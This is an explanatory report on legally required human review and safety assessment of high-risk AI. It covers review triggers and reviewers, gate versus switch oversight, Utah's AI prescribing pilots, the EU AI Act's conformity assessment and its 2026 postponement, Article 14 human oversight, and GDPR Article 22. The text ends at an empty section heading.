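# Mandatory human review and periodic safety assessment of high-risk AI: the EU and Chinese rules and the evidence on whether they work

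## What a review threshold is and how one is designed

Governments now require people to check certain AI systems before release, during use, or both. A review threshold is the condition that makes such a check compulsory. The condition may be a use, such as screening job applicants, a property of the software, such as the amount of computation used to train it, or an event, such as an accident. Below the threshold, testing and staff review are voluntary. The European Union and China both have long sets of such rules, while Canada and New York City have older, narrower ones.

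Most of these review practices predate AI. Inspection before sale comes from product-safety certification, which is used for lifts and medical devices. The practice of reviewing something again after it has been approved comes from research ethics boards, the committees that approve studies on human subjects. The idea that a person should review a computer's output before it affects somebody's life comes from data-protection law.

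### Approving a release and approving a decision

"Human approval" can mean either release approval or decision sign-off. In release approval, a person or body decides that a company may put a model or system into use. In decision sign-off, a person approves a single output or action before it takes effect. A law can require either one without the other.

Suppose a regulator tests software that looks for bleeding in head scans. The software misses the bleed in 300 of 10,000 old scans that show one, and the regulator decides that this is good enough for hospitals to buy it. This decision, called release approval, accepts a 3% miss rate. The regulator doesn't check whether the software misses a bleed in a particular patient's scan afterward. Unless another rule requires a radiologist's signature, the software's reading can go straight into the patient's file.

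Suppose the law requires a radiologist to sign every report but lets hospitals buy any software they like. The radiologist may well catch a finding the software missed in one scan. But if the misses are concentrated among older patients, or gradually increase after an update, the pattern appears only over hundreds of scans. Signing a report also doesn't assess whether the hospital should have the software at all. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar hospital example and gives these jobs to different people. A radiologist corrects a single report, a system designer watches for drift (a change in the model's performance over time) across many cases, and a compliance officer can order retraining. The paper groups checks on whether a system treats groups fairly with the slower work on aggregate data.

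The scope of a release approval also depends on whether it covers a model or a system. A model is the trained network, and a system is what somebody builds on it, including the interface, the standing instructions, the data it can reach and the actions it can take. One model may be part of thousands of systems. Testers who examine only the model learn what it can do, but not that one clinic's app restricts it to a short list of creams or that another company has connected it to a bank account and lets it spend money. Thresholds based on training computation apply to models, while thresholds based on a use, such as hiring or lending, apply to systems.

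### Trigger, reviewer, power, repetition

Whoever drafts a threshold has to decide what triggers the review, who conducts it, what the reviewer can do about a bad result, and when to repeat the review.

A list of sensitive uses is probably the easiest trigger to apply, since a company knows whether it is selling software for grading exams. But the list doesn't cover uses that legislators failed to foresee until someone amends it. Training computation is useful because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. But computation is a proxy, and as training methods improve, the same amount produces a more capable model. Measured capability is closer to the risk itself, but it depends on the test, and a developer that runs its own test has some reason not to be thorough.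 A count of users shows how many people a failure could reach, but only after release. A change to the system or an incident can also trigger a review, which can address what an earlier approval could not have covered. Both triggers need definitions that companies will want to dispute, because developers update their products constantly and most faults hurt nobody.

The developer knows the product best and has the most to lose from a bad result. A paid outside assessor is more independent, but the developer often pays the fee. State staff have no such tie, though they may lack access or expertise. The operator (the hospital or bank that uses the system) sees how it behaves on real cases but usually cannot inspect its internal workings.

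Reviewers may have the power to advise, to veto a launch, or to halt something already running, and one Utah programme has bodies of each kind. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs agreements that temporarily relax a state rule for one company's AI product. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that regulates the field, usually the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign, and can therefore veto an agreement. The office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason.

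The state's Medical Licensing Board has neither power. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter objecting to a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, an article by the law firm Hooper Lundy, describes the letter as a strong recommendation to suspend the pilot. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and the pilot continued. The office reports that it met with the board to work through the concerns, and at some point it tightened the pilot's conditions and removed two drugs from its list. The board's advice may have influenced these changes.

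A rule can require reassessment periodically, after a change, after an incident, or in any combination of these. Periodic assessment can catch a slow decline that no single event would reveal, but it also spends effort on systems where nothing has happened. Reassessment after a change focuses effort where the risk is, provided the developer admits that the change matters. Reassessment after an incident depends on somebody noticing the incident and reporting it.

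### Gates, switches and automation bias

People in the field often use the phrases human "in the loop" and "on the loop" without agreeing on what they mean. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace this spatial picture with a causal test of whether the process would produce a decision if the person did nothing.

When a decision cannot take effect until a person acts, Baum and Laux call that person's position a gate. Compulsory sign-off is a gate even when signing has become routine. It guarantees that somebody acted on every case, but not that they thought about it. It also takes staff time in proportion to the number of cases, which is the usual reason for wanting to remove it.

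If the process runs by default and a person can step in to prevent, modify or override its result, that person is a supervisor, or a switch. Baum and Laux draw the line partway along an older scale of automation levels, between software that acts only if a human approves (a gate) and software that gives a human a limited time to object (a switch). They see this as a difference in kind, although the scale treats it as one more step. This seems right, since an absent human blocks every action in the first case and permits every action in the second. A supervisor who watches live can stop the current decision, but one who reads the logs afterwards can affect only later decisions. Baum and Laux class the human oversight required by the EU's AI Act as a switch, and note that lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, as requiring a gate. A supervisor must also be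 able to intervene in practice, and Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A person may follow a wrong recommendation, or may miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The bias affects gates as much as switches, since a radiologist who has signed two hundred correct reports in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. How strong it is in practice has to be tested by experiment. Whether the reviewer reaches a judgement before seeing the machine's answer or only through it matters a lot for the design of a threshold. Baum and Laux point out that a person's value as an independent check often depends on this, and they treat it as a separate dimension from gate and switch.

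### A worked example: acne prescriptions in Utah

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not visited a doctor. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the system picks from a set of preapproved topical treatments. The table is based on the company's own description, as quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

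| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Can they stop a prescription before it goes out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (at least four weeks) | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription | Yes |
| 2 (at least eight weeks) | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | No |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect | No |

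Other accounts differ in the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician in stage one, daily reviews in stage two and a weekly sample in stage three. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's chief medical adviser says stage two covers the next 500 or so patients, which would bring the total to about 600.

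In Utah, what the software is used for triggers the review. Practising medicine there ordinarily requires a licence, so a company that wants its software to prescribe needs the state's agreement first. Review then becomes lighter once the patient count reaches 100, whereas passing a threshold usually makes review stricter. To move to the lighter review, the company also needs 95% agreement between the system and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

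The choice of what to count can matter a good deal. Doctronic's refill pilot originally moved to its lighter review phase after 250 prescriptions in total. A company could in principle have reached that total on a few common drugs and then moved to lighter review for all the others. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of medications before that group advances.

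Before the acne pilot launched, the state office, practising clinicians and the licensing division reviewed the proposal, and members of the medical board helped develop the pilot. Once patients enrol, a team of physicians reviews the system's work case by case. The team includes the company's own chief medical adviser, so not all of the reviewers are from outside the company. The state receives monthly reports and must conduct audits, and the office says it verifies the key figures.

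Physicians can veto each prescription in stage one, but in stage two a review can only lead to a correction after the patient has the prescription. A physician's name stays on the prescription in both stages. The office says that in the refill pilots a physician signs "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". A signature through a protocol reflects a limit set in advance rather than decision sign-off, and a patient who reads the name on the label cannot tell which it is.

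Reviews take place monthly, through the reports and the sample, and after incidents, since every side effect goes to a physician. Changes also trigger review. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires every party to sign any written amendment to the company's proposal or safety protocol. The agreement expires after twelve months, but the state may extend it by a year up to twice, so the pilot can last three years at most.

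Suppose that in stage three the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, ten of them wrong in a way that causes no side effect and no escalation. A 10% sample should catch one of the ten on average, and about a third of the time it will catch none. The sample is good for detecting a system that makes many mistakes but poor for finding individual ones.

The conditions for leaving stage one are also weaker than they look. If the treatment seriously harmed one patient in a hundred, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no such harm among the first 100. And because two physicians screen every prescription, an absence of harm would reflect their work as well as the system's. The agreement rate measures the AI more directly, but the required rate is slightly below the 96%-plus that the company had reported before the launch. According to the company, the physicians judge a prescription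 that the AI has already written, so some of their agreement may be automation bias. The rate would be more reliable if they prescribed first and compared afterwards.

In practice, Utah has given release approval for one product and one purpose, because the pilot could not start without the state's signature. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states in the agreement that the document grants relief only from state rules and is not an "endorsement or approval" of the company's use of AI. Federal law still applies. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether the software is a medical device and, if so, whether the Food and Drug Administration, the federal medicines and devices regulator, needed to review it before the pilot began. Having two physicians sign each of the first 100 prescriptions does not answer those questions.

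## EU: assessment before a high-risk system reaches the market

The EU's AI Act, which applies in all 27 member states, sets longer and more detailed conditions for releasing a high-risk system than Utah set for Nolla Health. But Nolla needed Utah's approval before its software could prescribe anything, whereas for most uses the Act lets the maker check its own compliance without an authority's approval. These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, days before many of them were due to start, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The new wording is in the Official Journal's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) merges it into the rest of the Act.

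Most of the work before release falls on the provider, the party that develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system in its own work, has fewer duties.

### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 gives two ways for an AI system to be classed as high-risk, one of which depends on product law. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system that is one of these products, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product law requires a third-party check before sale. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

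The 2026 regulation narrowed the first condition. Software that a company uses only for convenience, performance optimisation or quality control, with no safety aspect, no longer counts as a safety component. A feature that schedules lifts to shorten waiting times is therefore outside the rules, unless its failure would endanger passengers, in which case a new Article 6(1b) covers it. A product that needs a third-party check only for something like radio interference is also outside the rules.

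The other way is a list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including public benefits, credit scoring, life and health insurance, and emergency dispatch
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- courts and elections

The Commission can add uses to the list without a new law, but only within these eight areas and only if the new use is at least as risky as those already listed. Adding a use outside these areas would require the full legislative process.

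A provider can argue that its system is not high-risk even though its use is listed in Annex III. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must also do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of something a person has already done, look for patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The fourth condition is loose, since nearly any scoring tool prepares somebody's assessment.

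The profiling rule closes most of that gap. A system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, whatever else the provider can show. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance, health or finances. Ranking loan applicants by expected default is profiling, but checking whether they have attached a payslip probably isn't.

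A provider that exempts its system must write down its reasons before release, register the system in a public EU database and give the written assessment to a national authority on request. It does not need an authority's approval first. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement for many of these systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the EU's data-protection authorities, doctors' and consumer organisations and civil society groups all objected. The final regulation kept registration but shortened the entry. The provider must still state which of the four descriptions it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its grounds in the database or list the countries where it sells the system. The public can therefore see that a provider has exempted its system, but not its reasoning.

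### Testing against the provider's own thresholds

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs for the whole life of the product. The provider identifies known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them under normal use and foreseeable misuse, updates the assessment with what it learns after release, and takes measures against the risks. It should first try to eliminate each risk through design. If it cannot, it adds controls. It also gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The duty covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce.

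Testing can happen at any point in development, but some of it must come before release. The provider has to test "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Setting thresholds in advance is a good rule, because it stops a company from deciding what is good enough after seeing its results. But the Act doesn't set the thresholds itself. It also requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" without specifying who decides. Where no outside body takes part, the provider chooses the metrics, sets the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

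The results go into the technical documentation, which the provider must complete before release and keep up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, including the system's purpose and design, its training data, the metrics and why they are appropriate, dated and signed test reports, accuracy for particular groups of people, and the measures that let people oversee the system in use (Article 14, covered below). The provider must also declare the accuracy levels in the instructions for use, so deployers can see them.

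Article 17 also requires providers to have a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data handling, incident reporting and product changes, and defined staff responsibilities. Providers must specify how often they will test. Smaller companies can meet some of these documentation and quality duties in a simplified form.

### Who carries out the conformity assessment

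A conformity assessment is a check of whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 sets out two main routes for the uses listed in Annex III.

Under the internal control route, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the product match that documentation.

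The alternative is a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. The provider chooses and pays it. The body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation, and can have full access to the training and test data if necessary. It can demand more tests, and must run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can inspect the trained model. If the system fails, the body must refuse the certificate, and if the fault lies in the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Notified bodies must also tell one another about refusals, which makes it harder for a provider to take a rejected system to a more lenient assessor unnoticed.

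Which assessment routes are open to some providers depends on harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

| System | Who assesses it before release |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, if the provider has applied harmonised standards in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
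| Biometric systems, if standards are missing or the provider has applied only part of them | A notified body |
| The other seven areas of Annex III | The provider alone |
| Products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the product law names, which may be a notified body |
| Cars, aircraft, trains and, since 2026, machinery | Outside this procedure; the sector's own law applies |

Biometric systems here are those that identify people remotely, recognise emotions, or sort people by sensitive characteristics. When police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use such a system, a public market surveillance authority, which polices products already on sale, takes the place of the notified body. When a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office generally oversees it. If that system needs a third-party check, the Commission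 is responsible for the check and delegates the work to notified bodies.

Not every product covered by the products row needs a third-party check. An AI component makes a product high-risk only if the product law calls for such a check, but some product laws let a manufacturer assess itself instead if it follows harmonised standards. The 2026 regulation confirms that adding high-risk AI does not remove this option, provided the manufacturer also applies standards or equivalent Commission specifications covering all of the AI requirements.

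After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and, for most Annex III uses, registers the system. Providers of software that grades exams, screens benefit claims or scores borrowers therefore approve their own systems for release. Authorities can step in afterwards and have a right to the documentation, the training and test data and, in some circumstances, the source code. The Commission can also, without a new law, require notified bodies to assess systems in any of the seven self-assessed areas. It would first consider whether notified bodies have the capacity and how well self-assessment has worked, though there is no experience of self-assessment so far.

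### Changes, monitoring and expiry dates

A system that has passed its conformity assessment needs a new one after a substantial modification. Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's purpose. Changes that the provider described in advance do not count, even when the system keeps learning from new data. This exemption makes sense for software that is updated every week, but it gives providers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can.

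Who decides whether a change is substantial depends on the assessment route. A provider with a certificate has to tell the notified body about any change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose, and the body decides whether a supplement to the certificate is enough. A provider that assessed its own system makes the decision itself.

Providers must also monitor their systems after release, collecting and reviewing experience from use to find out whether anything needs correcting. They must follow a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Act originally required the Commission to impose a single template for these plans. The 2026 regulation replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Deployers must monitor too, and if they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend use and inform the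 provider and the authority.

Strictly speaking, the Act requires periodic assessment only where a notified body has issued a certificate. A certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for a product, and the provider needs a reassessment to extend it. While the certificate is valid, the notified body periodically audits the provider's quality management system and may test the AI again as part of an audit. The Act sets no interval for these audits. If the notified body finds that a system no longer complies, it can restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate.

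Self-assessed systems receive no certificate, so their assessments have no expiry date. Article 9 requires "regular systematic review and updating" of the risk management system, but the provider sets the interval and does the reviewing. A credit-scoring system could in principle stay in use for ten years on its first assessment if its provider never judges a change to be substantial. A border agency's facial recognition system would be due for reassessment within four years if it holds a certificate. The difference results from who did the first assessment, and it is hard to see why lending software should drift less than facial recognition.

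### The deployer's impact assessment

The provider assesses a product without knowing exactly where it will be used. Article 27 therefore requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The requirement applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, for all Annex III uses except critical infrastructure. It also applies to anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

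The deployer has to describe the process in which it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what harm they could suffer. It also has to describe how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how those affected can complain. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard form, and updates the assessment if the facts change.

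The authority receives the assessment but does not have to approve it, and Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the deployer must abandon the plan. A deployer may also reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case, or one that the provider wrote. The 2026 regulation also lets deployers copy in relevant parts of the data-protection assessment that the GDPR already requires. The main benefit is probably that somebody in the organisation has to name the people at risk before the system starts. Public bodies must also put a summary of the findings in the EU database, where journalists and campaigners can check it.

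### A CV-screening tool, from design to update

Software that reads job applications, scores each candidate from 0 to 100 and shows a recruiter the best twenty falls under Annex III, which lists systems that "analyse and filter job applications". The company selling it could not claim an exemption by arguing that a recruiter makes the decision and the score is only preparatory work, because scoring people on their likely performance at work is profiling, which rules out the exemption. A simpler tool that copies names, dates and degrees from CVs into a uniform table has a better case for exemption, but its maker would still have to register it and keep on file its reasons for claiming the exemption.

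The company then lists the risks, including that the tool may pass over qualified women. To measure this risk, it compares the shares of qualified men and qualified women that the tool shortlists, and it decides in advance to accept a gap of at most five percentage points. It tests the tool on past applications from 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women, and the tool shortlists 780 men and 740 women. The gap is four percentage points, so the tool passes.

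It would have failed with a limit of three points, and Article 9 does not specify which limit to use. With groups of this size, the margin of error is nearly four points in either direction, so the true gap could be anywhere from close to zero to almost eight points. Since the Act refers to probabilistic thresholds, a strict reader could require the company to show, at a stated confidence level, that the gap is below five points, and the same result would then count as a failure. If the recruiters whose habits the software learned also decided which past applicants were qualified, the test may miss the bias it was meant to find.

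The company documents all this, checks its own file under the internal control procedure, signs the declaration, adds a digital CE marking and registers the tool. No one outside the company has to read the file before the first sale.

A supermarket chain that buys the tool does not need to do an impact assessment, because it is a private company and hiring is not one of the two private-sector uses listed in Article 27. It must still tell applicants that it uses the system. A city council that buys the same tool must do the impact assessment and register its use.

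A year later the company retrains the model on new applications. If it described this retraining and its limits in the original file, it needs no new assessment. An unplanned switch to another supplier's underlying language model does require a new assessment if it affects compliance, and the company decides whether it does.

An employer can also become a provider without intending to. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An employer that sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore be responsible for risk management, testing, documentation and conformity assessment.

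### What the 2026 regulation postponed

The AI Act was originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in products from 2 August 2027. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | The Commission must specify where product law already protects people well enough to limit duties under the AI Act |
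| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for Annex III uses |
| 28 January 2028 | Notified bodies under product law must have applied for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in products; matching requirements for machinery must apply |
| 2 August 2030 | Systems intended for public authorities must comply even if they were on the market before the rules began |

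The preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union gives the reasons. Standards were late and member states were late in setting up authorities and assessment arrangements, so companies faced a heavier burden than legislators had expected.

In March 2026 Niestadt reported that consultations had found a lack of harmonised standards for the high-risk requirements and delays in designating national authorities and conformity assessment bodies. The July regulation still cited delays with the standards and authorities. It directs the Commission to have supporting measures ready "in due time" but sets no date for the standards themselves. If the standards remain late, the Commission can write common specifications to serve the same purpose.

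The two shortages make each other worse. Without standards or common specifications, every biometric system has to go to a notified body and manufacturers lose the option to assess AI products themselves, so demand for notified bodies is highest when there are fewest of them. To ease the shortage, the regulation lets bodies that already certify medical devices or lifts assess the AI in those products too, if an earlier check has confirmed their independence and competence. According to the preamble, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it about six months before the product rules start. The article itself only sets a deadline for the bodies to apply for designation, so they may be able to continue while their applications are pending, though the text does not settle this.

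### Was the delay justified?

The argument for delay is that the standards are missing. Companies must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but without a standard that defines it they have to guess, and a wrong guess would hurt small companies most. Niestadt cites a Commission estimate that changing the timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Industry groups agreed on a delay but not on its form. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the start date to depend on the availability of standards, while CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, asked for fixed dates. The Commission had proposed a movable date with a final deadline, but the legislators chose the two fixed dates that CCIA Europe had asked for.

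Consumer and civil society groups opposed the delay or doubted the need for it. The savings estimate covers what companies would spend, and the Commission did no separate impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical. There is therefore no official estimate of how much the delay harms people whom a faulty system turns down for a job or a loan. Other laws, including the GDPR and anti-discrimination laws, protect them in the meantime, but the Commission calls existing legislation insufficient for the specific problems AI creates.

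Under Article 111, a system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. One lawful sale before the deadline also exempts later copies of the same model. The postponement therefore exempts systems that companies first sell during the extra sixteen months. If the CV tool goes on sale in November 2027 and its design stays the same, the supermarket can keep using it without a conformity assessment, while the council's version must comply by August 2030. Software rarely stays the same for long, which limits the damage. But the Act does not define a significant change, and a provider with an exempt product has a reason to call its updates minor.

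The delay is easier to defend for biometric systems and products than for hiring, credit, education and benefits, because a provider cannot get a certificate from a notified body that does not exist. Providers in the latter areas assess themselves, whether or not standards are available, and can already list their risks, set a pass mark and test against it. Without the delay, they would have been less certain that an authority would accept the result. That is a real drawback, but the regulation postponed the requirements for these uses by longer than it did for products.

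## EU: human oversight of high-risk systems in use

The conformity assessment takes place before anyone relies on a high-risk system. Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight once the system is running, when people have to notice its mistakes. The July 2026 regulation postponed this duty along with the other high-risk rules, but Osborne Clarke's merged text shows no change to the article's wording.

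### What the provider must build

The provider must design the system, including a suitable interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under Article 14(2), oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The Act requires accuracy separately, so a provider cannot sell an unreliable system on the grounds that somebody will catch its errors.

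Under Article 14(3), the provider can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. If a bank uses software that scores loan applicants and refuses those who score too low, a built-in measure might be a screen that shows what lowered the score and lets a credit officer reverse the refusal. A measure for the bank to carry out might be having an officer review every refusal close to the cut-off. The instructions for use must describe the oversight measures.

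The measures must also be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Software that sends refusal letters by itself needs closer oversight than software that shows a score to an officer who then decides. The Act gives no scale for this, so for most listed uses the provider alone judges how much oversight is enough.

Article 14(4) lists five things that the people overseeing the system must be able to do.

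| Ability | What it could mean for the loan software |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The officer knows that scores are unreliable for recent immigrants, and can see when refusals suddenly double |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training and on-screen warnings remind the officer not to accept scores unthinkingly |
| Interpret the output correctly | The officer knows what default rate a score of 600 corresponds to |
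| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The officer can grant a loan that the software refused |
| Intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | The officer can switch off automatic refusals, and new applications go to staff |

The ability to override is the strongest of the five requirements, because it must exist "in any particular situation". The requirement on automation bias is much weaker, because it calls only for awareness, and a person who knows about the bias can still show it. All five apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that its product doesn't need one of them.

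The phrase about a safe state matters because stopping a system could do more harm than the fault, for example if software that ranks emergency calls stops and there is no manual queue to replace it.

### The staff a deployer must assign

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank clerk who needs a manager's permission to depart from the system's score arguably lacks that authority, even if the software lets the clerk override it.

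The Act sets no qualification, minimum training or maximum caseload. An officer who gets 240 cases in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. A regulator could perhaps count adequate time as part of "necessary support", but the text doesn't mention time.

Deployers may organise their staff as they like, as long as they carry out the measures the provider has indicated and follow the instructions for use. A provider can therefore create a duty that the Act doesn't impose. If the instructions require the bank to have an officer approve every refusal near the cut-off, the bank must do so. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs that are under their control, generally for at least six months.

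### A power to override, without a general duty to approve

Article 14(4) does not require anyone to approve a decision before it takes effect. The loan software could send out 10,000 refusals without approval and still comply, as long as trained people could monitor it, reverse its refusals and stop it. In Baum and Laux's terms, the Act requires a switch but not a gate. A provider might conclude that sign-off is the only measure that matches the risk in some settings, but the Act leaves that judgement to the provider.

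Approving all 10,000 refusals at two minutes each would take staff 333 hours. But the power to override a refusal helps only applicants whose cases someone reviews, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of cases to review.

### Two people must confirm a biometric match

Under Article 14(5), the deployer of a remote biometric identification system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. These systems identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The rule doesn't cover one-to-one checks, such as a passport gate that compares a traveller with the photo in their passport.

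How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1%. But if every mistake involves a lookalike who would fool anyone, the rate stays at 10%. The word "separately" suggests that the reviewers should judge independently, though the article doesn't specify whether the second may see the first one's answer.

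The two-person rule applies to law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum unless EU or national law deems it disproportionate. An exemption can be justified because a small border post may have one officer on duty at night, and police looking for an armed suspect may not have time to find a second reviewer. But a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exemption can remove the safeguard where mistakes do the most harm. A shop that was allowed to use facial recognition against banned customers would still need two people to confirm a match.

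Police need authorisation to use these systems after the event, for instance on recorded footage, to search for a particular suspect or convicted person. It must come from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review, and police must request it beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts linked to the offence. Because authorisation doesn't confirm that a match is correct, Article 26(10) also bars police from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely on" the system's output.

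### When a human decision still counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018 and covers far more than policing, uses much the same phrase. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that EU data-protection authorities read this as a ban, which companies must respect even if nobody complains.

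Despite the ban, Article 22 lets a company automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. A lender that can show contractual necessity may therefore refuse applicants automatically and provide a human reviewer only to those who ask.

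The authorities' 2017 guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review". A lender without an exception therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by hiring someone to approve every score.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a bank "draws strongly" on it. The agency that calculated the score then falls under Article 22, even though a person at the bank formally decides. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose customers, such as banks, use its scores to decide whom to accept. On a narrower reading, Article 22 would restrict neither SCHUFA, which makes no decision, nor the bank, whose decision isn't automated.

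The test has no numerical threshold. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants who score below 500, its officers are clearly drawing strongly on the score, but if it refuses 60 of every 100, they might be weighing other things too. The same reasoning could apply to a company that ranks job applicants for employers, although the Court ruled only on credit scores.

In the largest recent case, the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber about €825 million in August 2026 for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. The European Data Protection Board's notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, cites Article 22 and the duty to inform people. The investigation covered 2018 to 2022 and followed complaints from 171 French drivers. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the software could suspend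 drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that no person reviewed the deactivations and that Uber has appealed. Because the fine concerned decisions made without any reported human review, it doesn't settle how much review is enough.

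Article 22 of the GDPR still has its original wording. The Commission proposed changing it, including its reading as a ban, in a wider package of amendments to data law. The digital-rights network EDRi notes in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text among member states appeared to drop the change. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 but still had to negotiate with the Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). In mid-November, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) still described the package as a proposal, so the change could return. The United Kingdom, which kept its own copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU, replaced its Article 22 in February 2026 with rules that permit most significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards.

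The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so one system may have to satisfy both.

| Rule | Must a person act before the decision takes effect? | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14: high-risk systems in general | No, but people must be able to override and stop the system | The five abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate" |
| AI Act, Article 14(5): remote biometric identification | Yes, two people must confirm the match | Policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a law considers the rule disproportionate |
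| GDPR, Article 22: decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Yes, and the review must be meaningful | Contract, authorisation by law, explicit consent |

The loan software could meet Article 14 and still put the bank in breach of Article 22 if it refuses people automatically and no exception applies. The provider could also breach Article 14 if its software gives the bank's officers no way to interpret the score, however carefully they review each case.

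### Adding a person does not make a system low-risk

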